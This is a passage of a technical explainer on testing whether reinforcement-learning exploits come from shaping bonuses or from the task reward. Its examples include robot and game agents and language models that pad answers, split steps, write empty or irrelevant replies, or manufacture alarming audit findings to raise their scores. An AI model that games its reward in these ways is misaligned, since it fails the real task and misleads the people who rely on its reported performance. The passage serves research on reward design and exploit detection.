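To correct outdated value estimates, the designer can freeze the policy and train only the critic, the network that estimates values, on $R$. *ADEPT* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained a new critic for 20 iterations before updating the policy for robot hands that had learned to move objects into a target position and then had to insert pegs. *EVPO* (2026) used 200 critic-only steps in experiments with puzzle games.

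When Lee and colleagues simply continued training the robot hands on the new task, with its new reward and some new observations, success at moving objects fell to zero within a few updates. A designer tracking only an exploit would have seen it disappear too. At a policy learning rate of $10^{-3}$, all ten runs with a refitted critic failed. At $10^{-5}$, refitting the critic raised average training success from 28% to 46%. The designer should therefore use a low learning rate and track some ordinary skill, such as walking without falling, alongside the exploit.

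A low training loss doesn't prove that the critic is accurate. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that when rewards are close to zero, the loss tends to zero regardless of the critic's accuracy. A better check is to run the frozen policy and compare the critic's predictions with the discounted task returns the policy collects.

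Refitting can also make training unstable. *Policy Decorator* (2024) reports a test with soft actor-critic, which can automatically adjust how strongly it encourages random actions. The researchers held that setting fixed while they trained the critic. When they then let the algorithm adjust it, three of six runs became unstable.

The designer can restore exploration by resetting the exploration settings to their early-training values. If the goal is still too far away for the agent to reach, the designer can start some episodes partway along the reference route. This lets the agent experience the goal reward without changing $R$.

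If the algorithm learns from stored transitions, those transitions may still contain rewards calculated as $R + F$, so the agent would keep learning from the shaping term after the designer had switched it off. The designer should recalculate the stored rewards under $R$, which is easy if the code recorded each term separately.

Refitting the critic and adding exploration can remove an exploit by themselves, so the experiment needs a control copy of the checkpoint that receives the same treatment but keeps $F$, with its critic refitted to $R + F$. If the exploit disappears only in the copy without $F$, the shaping term was sustaining it. If it disappears in both, the refitting or extra exploration may have removed it. If it persists in both and the reference policy scores higher under $R$, the copy without $F$ is stuck on a policy that is suboptimal under $R$.

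### How long earlier behaviour lasts

Fading $F$ out gradually doesn't remove the need for these controls. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) proves that a fading shaping bonus stops affecting the reward once its weight reaches zero, but notes that this does not undo earlier updates. There is also little evidence that the change needs to be gradual. Freitag and colleagues compared instant switches with transitions of up to 200,000 steps and found broadly similar results, with a slight advantage for longer transitions. However, they were adding penalties to a reward that stayed in place, so removing a large shaping term could be more disruptive. For diagnosis, an instant switch is useful because it gives a clear point from which to measure persistence.

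Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured how quickly an exploit disappears. They trained a language model to write programs and rewarded it using a test suite with three loopholes. After about 180 steps, 40% of its answers passed the faulty tests but failed a complete set. They then copied the model and rewarded one copy using the complete tests. Its exploit rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The complete tests gave partial credit, so the model got more feedback than an agent would under a sparse reward.

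In the same experiment, one copy received random rewards, and its rate of exploit-like answers also fell, to between 4% and 7%. The exploit's disappearance therefore doesn't show that the new reward favours the intended behaviour, so the designer also needs to check that the task return rises. Another copy trained on the complete tests for 80 steps and then went back to the faulty ones. Its exploit rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Switching $F$ back on is therefore a quick second check of the cause, but a policy that has stopped exploiting may need little training to start again.

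Earlier goals can last much longer when later training gives the agent no reason to abandon them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and each step that didn't reach it lost 0.1. They trained 12 agents on one goal each for 3 million steps, then trained copies of them on a second goal for another 3 million steps, giving 96 two-stage agents. To measure what each agent had learned to seek, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running 100 episodes for each pair of objects.

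Preferences from the first stage survived the whole second stage. For example, an agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue and diamond-shaped objects to others, and also valued crosses. The training curves showed little sign of this, because performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. Brown and Young also fitted models to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. A model that used only the last stage correctly predicted the preferred object in 77% of clear-cut comparisons, compared with 88% for one that used every stage.

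This doesn't mean that an exploit will survive 3 million steps after $F$ is gone. In these two-stage runs the old goal was absent from the second stage, so the agent never lost reward by pursuing it. A marker loop, by contrast, remains available during further training, and an agent that finds the goal can learn that looping reduces its reward. Brown and Young also used only one algorithm, one kind of maze and one seed per training history. Still, their result suggests testing the agent in layouts that the continued training didn't include, because an exploit might disappear from familiar rooms and remain in others.

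The length of training before $F$ is switched off may also matter, and the designer can check this by switching $F$ off at checkpoints from several stages of training. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses a similar design in a simulated lever-pressing task, where 100 to 2,000 trials of rewarded pressing are followed by 750 trials in which pressing earns nothing.

### Starting from the reference policy

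In the last procedure, the designer starts from the reference policy instead, trains it on $R$ alone and checks whether it drifts into the exploit. This avoids the main weakness of training from scratch, because the agent already reaches the goal and so receives the sparse reward.

If the reference is a script or a demonstration, the designer first trains a network to imitate it. The designer then fits a critic to $R$ with the policy frozen, removes any reward for imitation, and continues training at a low learning rate with several seeds. This takes about as much compute as continuing from the exploit, plus the compute for the imitation stage.

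If the agent drifts into the exploit and its task return rises, that is strong evidence that the task reward has a flaw a learner can find. If the exploit becomes more common while the task return stays level, $R$ doesn't distinguish the two behaviours. If the task return falls, the training has probably damaged the policy. If the agent stays with the reference behaviour, that is weaker evidence against such a flaw, because the exploit may score higher under $R$ but be too different from the reference behaviour for the agent to discover.

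*Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge* (Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś, 2018) trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge using the game's score and recordings of expert play. One agent averaged 27,052 points, but some episodes exceeded 100,000 because the agents had found a previously unreported bug, and the highest score was 804,900. Unlike the procedure here, the experiment kept a term encouraging imitation throughout training. That term should have kept the agents close to expert play, but the recordings may also have helped them reach the bug.

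An agent that departs from the reference behaviour isn't always exploiting the reward. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), an agent beat its demonstration's 71,500 points partly by collecting more diamonds. It also took a different route after a key reappeared, which the researchers hadn't known could happen. Someone has to watch the new behaviour and decide whether it is worse than the old one.

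Even if an exploit survives under $R$, it may be fixable without changing the reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another bug in the game, in which an agent carrying a key jumps from a rope onto a platform. The game takes the key and awards points, and since the key in the first room reappears, the agent can repeat this forever. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which need a new scoring rule, from loosely constrained environments, which need a bug fix or an explicit restriction, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Fixing how the agent collides with the platform would remove the loop without changing what the score is meant to reward.

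### Result patterns

| Procedure | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on R | Neither the exploit nor success appears | No conclusion about R |
| Training from scratch on R | The exploit appears and matches or beats the reference's task return | Task-reward flaw |
| Scoring recorded episodes | The exploit scores below the reference under R | The exploit is not optimal under R |
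| Scoring recorded episodes | The exploit scores at least as high under R | Task-reward flaw |
| Value iteration | The exploit is optimal under R + F but not under R | Shaping artifact, if the small version is faithful |
| Value iteration | The exploit is optimal under R, alone or in a tie | Task-reward flaw, or a fault in the environment |
| Continuing with F at zero | The exploit fades, task return recovers, and the twin keeps exploiting | The shaping term sustained the exploit |
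| Continuing with F at zero | The exploit fades in the twin as well | Refitting or extra exploration may have removed it |
| Continuing with F at zero | The exploit persists, though the reference scores higher under R | Stuck learner |
| Continuing with F at zero | The exploit and ordinary skills both vanish | Unstable training; repeat with a lower learning rate |
| Starting from the reference | The agent drifts into the exploit and task return rises | Task-reward flaw that a learner can find |
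| Starting from the reference | The agent keeps the intended behaviour | No incentive under R to exploit, or an exploit too hard to find from there |

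## Applying the tests to language models trained on several rewards

Training on the task reward alone usually works for a language model, though it often teaches a grid-world agent nothing. The language model has already learned from a lot of text, so it gets some answers right before reinforcement learning begins, and even a sparse reward gives it something to learn from. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, only on whether its final answers were correct. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 48.3%.

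In this kind of training, the language model is the policy, the question is the starting state, and the whole answer can count as a single action. The task reward usually comes from checking the final answer or from a judge, another language model that grades answers against written criteria. Designers add bonuses for following a format, staying under a length limit, calling tools such as a search engine, or writing reasoning steps that look correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping component gives the model something new to exploit.

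The outcome-or-hint rule still applies. A length limit belongs in the task reward if users pay for every word, but it is a hint if the designer only thinks shorter reasoning tends to be better. A format bonus is usually a hint, unless another program has to read the answer.

The mathematical check is quick for language models. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero adds the same total to every answer to a given question, so a bonus that only some answers earn is not potential-based. Almost every format, length or tool bonus therefore fails the check, and the designer has to rely on the other tests.

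| Test | Version for language models | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing returns | Sample many answers from both models and average correctness and each bonus separately | The algorithm may rescale the sum before learning from it |
| Logging components | Plot each bonus beside a check that training never uses | A judge used as the outside check may share the training judge's biases |
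| Ablation | Retrain the same starting model without the bonus | Removing a term can rescale the others |
| Task reward alone | Train only on correctness, called an outcome-only run | The model may never try the behaviour that the bonus encouraged |

The outside check stands in for what the designer wants. It could be benchmark accuracy, human grading, or a judge built on a different model. An early checkpoint can again serve as the reference policy.

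### How group normalisation changes the weight of a bonus

GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, normalises the summed reward within each group of answers to the same question. An answer's normalised reward, called its advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer. If the standard deviation of the group's rewards is $\sigma$, and two answers are equally correct but only one earns a bonus of size $w$, their advantages differ by $w/\sigma$. This is the bonus's effective weight, and it changes from question to question because $\sigma$ does.

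Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and good formatting earns 0.1. The model gives four answers to a hard question and four to an easy one, and two answers in each group are well formatted.

| Answer | Hard question: correct? | Total | Advantage | Easy question: correct? | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, formatted | Yes | 1.1 | +1.09 | Yes | 1.1 | +1.00 |
| B, unformatted | Yes | 1.0 | +0.90 | Yes | 1.0 | −1.00 |
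| C, formatted | No | 0.1 | −0.90 | Yes | 1.1 | +1.00 |
| D, unformatted | No | 0.0 | −1.09 | Yes | 1.0 | −1.00 |

On the hard question, formatting changes the advantage by 0.20 and correctness changes it by 1.99. On the easy question, formatting alone changes it by 2.00, so the bonus has ten times the effective weight and training makes two correct answers less likely. The bonus has the same effective weight if all four answers are wrong. A bonus of 0.001 would have almost the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. As the model improves, it gets all four answers right on more questions, so the bonus can gain influence during training even if its weight stays fixed.

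Dividing advantages by each group's standard deviation can also invalidate a comparison of returns. Suppose a bonus of 0.05 rewards padding. On nine questions in ten, the model is right with or without padding. On the tenth, padding lowers its accuracy from 80% to 20%. On average, padding loses 0.06 in task reward and gains 0.05 in shaping reward, so $\Delta R + \Delta F$ is −0.01 and the model appears to be a stuck learner. But if half of the answers in each large group contain padding, padding raises the advantage by 2 on the easy questions and lowers it by about 1.1 on the hard ones. The average effect is about +1.7, so training strongly encourages padding. The designer should calculate the shaped gap from the advantages that the algorithm used, just as they should use the clipped values when rewards are clipped.

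*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of this effect. In a large group with uncorrelated reward terms, the correlation between term $i$ and the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is that term's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. If two terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage therefore mostly tracks the term that varies more, even if the designer considers the other more important.

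In one experiment, a small Llama model learned to translate English into Japanese. One reward measured the accuracy of the translation and another measured the readability of the Japanese. The model used simpler and simpler words until it stopped writing Japanese. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

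Ichihara and colleagues then normalised each reward separately before adding them, which gives uncorrelated terms equal correlations with the advantage. The judge preferred the resulting model's translations 69% of the time. This shows that the way the algorithm combined the rewards contributed to the exploit. They did not train on accuracy alone, so the experiment has no outcome-only control.

The GDPO method of Liu and colleagues also normalises each term separately, then rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch. In the formatting example, with a weight of 0.1 applied after the first normalisation, formatting changes the advantage by 0.28 on both questions. But if the answers to each question in the batch were either all correct or all incorrect, the final rescaling would bring the difference back to 2.

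Not dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the bonus from growing on easy questions. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task, none of the model's answers on the test benchmark had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% with separate normalisation.

Normalising each reward separately also preserves information about which rewards an answer earned. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO treats two answers to the same question identically if their total rewards are equal. With equal weights, for example, a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format. To diagnose an exploit, the designer should log each term's standard deviation within groups and the share of groups in which every answer has the same correctness score.

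### Length and tool bonuses

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and a length bonus of up to 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Lowering the bonus's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it, so testing only weights between 0.5 and 1 would have missed the bonus's influence.

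Giving the length bonus only for correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model had scored 55.4%, with 86% of its answers overlong. Without an outcome-only run, it is unclear how much the original length bonus reduced accuracy.

Bonuses for using tools often change how a model does a task without making it much better at it. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could operate a computer by clicking on the screen or by calling text-based tools. A bonus for calling tools raised their use on spreadsheet tasks from 3% to 33%, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a tool bonus raised the share of answers that used a tool from about 20% to 100%, with only a modest gain in accuracy.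 Whether the extra calls count as an exploit depends on how much time or money they take from users. If they take either, the task reward should account for it.

A run that rewards only correctness can show whether a tool bonus is responsible for an exploit, but the result may not carry over to another model. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied a tool that lets a model crop and enlarge part of an image. It compared three kinds of training with the same budget: without the tool, with the tool but rewarding only correctness, and with the tool plus an extra 0.1 for correct answers that used it. The kind of training strongly affected how Qwen2.5-VL used the tool, but had much less effect on Qwen3-VL, which was already familiar with it.

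A model trained only on outcome rewards may also avoid redundant tool calls only because it rarely calls tools. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding every call led to many redundant ones, while a model trained only on accuracy made few calls. Another model, trained first with rewards for tool use and then on accuracy alone, still made about three to five calls per question after the tool rewards ended. The paper interprets this as evidence of a lasting strategy rather than temporary reward hacking. But persistence alone is weak evidence that the calls are useful, because a model can keep a habit after the reward that created it is removed.

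A tool penalty can cause the opposite exploit. *S1-VL* (2026) describes an efficiency term that gave a perfect score for using no tools, and the model stopped using them. The revised term gives nothing for zero calls, the full score for one call, and less for each further call. A separate bonus rewards using any tool. Tool use recovered, but a model that made a single pointless call would still earn both rewards.

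*LexiHorizon* (2026) tries to prevent such waste by multiplying the tool bonus by the accuracy reward. A fully correct answer earns 0.9 points, and each tool call adds 0.5% of that, up to 15% after 30 calls. Wrong answers earn no bonus, but the bonus can still make a less accurate model score higher. A model that is right 70% of the time and always makes 30 calls averages 0.7245 points, while one that is right 80% of the time without tools averages 0.72. If the algorithm normalises the total reward within groups, the bonus can also dominate the training signal when every answer in a group is correct.

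### Exploits of step-by-step rewards

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One run used only these step scores, and another used step scores for all of about 8,000 problems and also checked the final answer for about 800 of them. When they added up the step scores in the usual way, both runs collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average benchmark scores had fallen to about 30%, below the original model's 39.5%. A run that used only final-answer checks trained stably.

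The model learned from the summed scores to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it, because planning steps scored higher than calculations. The outcome-only run is good evidence that the step scores were at fault, but it also differed from the mixed run in checking answers to all 8,000 problems, ten times as many.

Cheng and colleagues also kept the mixed run's data but replaced the sum of future step scores with the lowest one, so writing more high-scoring steps could no longer increase an answer's value. This version trained stably and averaged 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for the outcome-only run. The collapse therefore came from adding up the step scores rather than from the number of checked answers. Removing the step scores altogether would have discarded useful guidance.

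In the run without any correctness reward, using the lowest score only delayed the exploit. At training step 270, the step scores rose while correctness, which the code logged but didn't use for training, fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant answers such as "Thank you", or to write nothing. The process reward model scored these outputs highly because it could not detect that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues report benchmark results for the best saved checkpoint, so this run's 49.3% does not reflect the later failure.

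*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same warning sign in a model trained to critique answers. Late in training, its process reward rose and its outcome reward fell as it repeated the same critiques.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found another exploit of step scores. They trained a verifier to judge each step of a mathematics solution and then give a verdict on the answer. One reward used only the verdict, while another gave 60% of its weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. Under the second reward, the model split simple arithmetic into many trivial steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training later took 39.

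Rahman and colleagues tested four rewards with this verifier, and the one with the step share performed worst. Training on the verdict alone reached 41.1% on three benchmarks, and an outcome-only run that checked the true answers reached 38%. Neither reward included the step share, so it is the likely cause of the extra steps.

The incentive to add steps was small before normalisation. If a solution contains one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by about 0.011. But when all answers in a group receive the same verdict, dividing by the standard deviation can make that difference much larger, which may explain why the model learned to exploit it.

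### Experiments with a known faulty term

In most real rewards, nobody knows in advance which term is at fault. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) avoided this problem by planting an exploit. A small Llama model wrote short texts that had to satisfy visible rules, such as using only lowercase letters. A hidden reward also paid for including an arbitrary word, such as "silver". The training reward was

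$$(1-w)\,R_{visible} + w\,R_{hidden}$$

so the weight $w$ controlled the faulty term, and setting it to zero removed the term.

With the same hidden reward, changing how the code scored the visible rules changed how quickly the exploit spread.

| Visible reward | How it behaved | Training steps until half the answers used the word |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must pass | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
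| Any one rule is enough | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. In both cases, most answers got the same visible reward, so nearly all the differences in their total reward came from the hidden reward. Banning the letter "v", and therefore the word "silver", also encouraged the exploit, because the ban made the visible reward harder to improve. An exploit may therefore come from the shaping term even if changing the task reward makes it appear sooner. Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

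A behaviour that is almost absent from the first training logs may still become common later, which is another reason to run ablations for long enough. When the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, the word "Tuesday" appeared in only 0.16% of stories at first. With a hidden reward for the word, the share reached 47.7% after 100 steps and was still rising.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* deliberately introduces faults into a judge's score. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary judge and added 0.5 points whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They tested four features (particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format), each on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and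 478.

The control used only the ordinary judge. The table compares benchmark scores after training on the matching dataset, leaving out the two settings without an exploit.

| Training | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | – |
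| Bonus for blessing phrases | – | 43.2 |

Every exploiting model scored below the control. On the health benchmark, two of them still beat the original model, so comparing them only with the original would have hidden the damage. The choice of outside check also mattered. On Arena-Hard, where another language model judges the answers, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5 and the control scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that this judge gives higher scores for some of the same features that the bonuses rewarded.

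Features that accompanied good answers early in training spread sooner. On the instruction dataset, the rewarded words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and the exploit began around step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers and did not begin to spread until about step 478. This fits the covariance analysis, in which a behaviour can spread partly because it accompanies success.

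The researchers also built an agent to find when an exploit began, using logs that contained only the prompts, answers, grading criteria and total scores. It compares answers from different stages of training, proposes a shortcut and measures how often it appears. The best version found the exploit in all six runs, with an average error of 20 training steps. Two monitors that followed a fixed procedure each missed the exploit in three runs. Such an agent could help when the code records only the total reward. This comparison doesn't measure false alarms, because every run contained an exploit.

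### When the task score is the fault

A language model can also exploit the score meant to define success. Rahman and colleagues found this when they removed the format rules from their verdict reward. The model attempted the assigned problem, then added a different problem that it could already solve. The verifier judged the added solution and gave it full marks. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps for two of the three verifiers, while accuracy fell almost to zero.

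The verdict was the task reward and directly rewarded the exploit, so the flaw was in the task reward. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, fixed it. A format rule that looks like optional shaping can therefore prevent exploits of the task reward.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, had to replace the task reward entirely. They trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to investigate other language models for unwanted behaviour. One reward scored how concerning the findings in a transcript were. Another gave a pass or fail for investigations of models with hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. The auditor exploited both, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. Each score defined the task, so these flaws were in the task reward.

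Rosu and Wang instead had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. They also filled half of each training batch with models that had no planted behaviour, so that the auditor had to learn when there was nothing to find. The comparisons were harder to exploit, and the models with no planted behaviour were necessary to keep false accusations rare.

After training, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Its score for avoiding false accusations was 99.6. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0. Training did not reward realism separately, so this improvement is useful evidence that the new reward didn't just create another exploit.

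### Learned rewards without separate terms

Many language models are trained with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each new answer a single score. The score has no separate terms to log or remove. It acts as the task reward if it is the only reward, but if the designer adds it to a correctness check as guidance, the whole score is a shaping term that an ablation can remove.

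To look inside such a score, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward from the change in a model's behaviour and split it into features. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training and $\pi_E$ the model afterwards. In the usual training method, which penalises large changes from $\pi_0$, the best policy satisfies

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

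where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $c(x)$ a number that is the same for every answer to that question. Answers that training made more likely therefore have a higher reconstructed reward.

IR³ trains a scoring network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original model. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then represents the scorer's internal activity as a small number of active features. Because the scorer's last layer is linear, each feature adds or subtracts a definite amount from the score. Given known examples of an exploit, IR³ flags features that raise the score on those examples and contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual.

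Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five known reward models. The reconstructed and original scores ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, IR³ flagged 22 features as suspicious, including ones for repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding. The flagged features were also better than the original reward score at separating exploiting answers from normal ones. Given one of each, they ranked the exploiting answer higher 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original score.

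Further training with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than the feature labels alone because changing the reward changed the behaviour.

IR³ works only after training and needs about 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so it is better at explaining a known exploit than discovering a new one. The reward it reconstructs also reflects whatever training made more common, which may include traits that only accompanied the rewarded behaviour. If the original reward model is available, the designer can check a suspicious feature by removing it from several answers and scoring both versions. For example, if deleting only the padding consistently lowers the scores, the reward model rewards padding.
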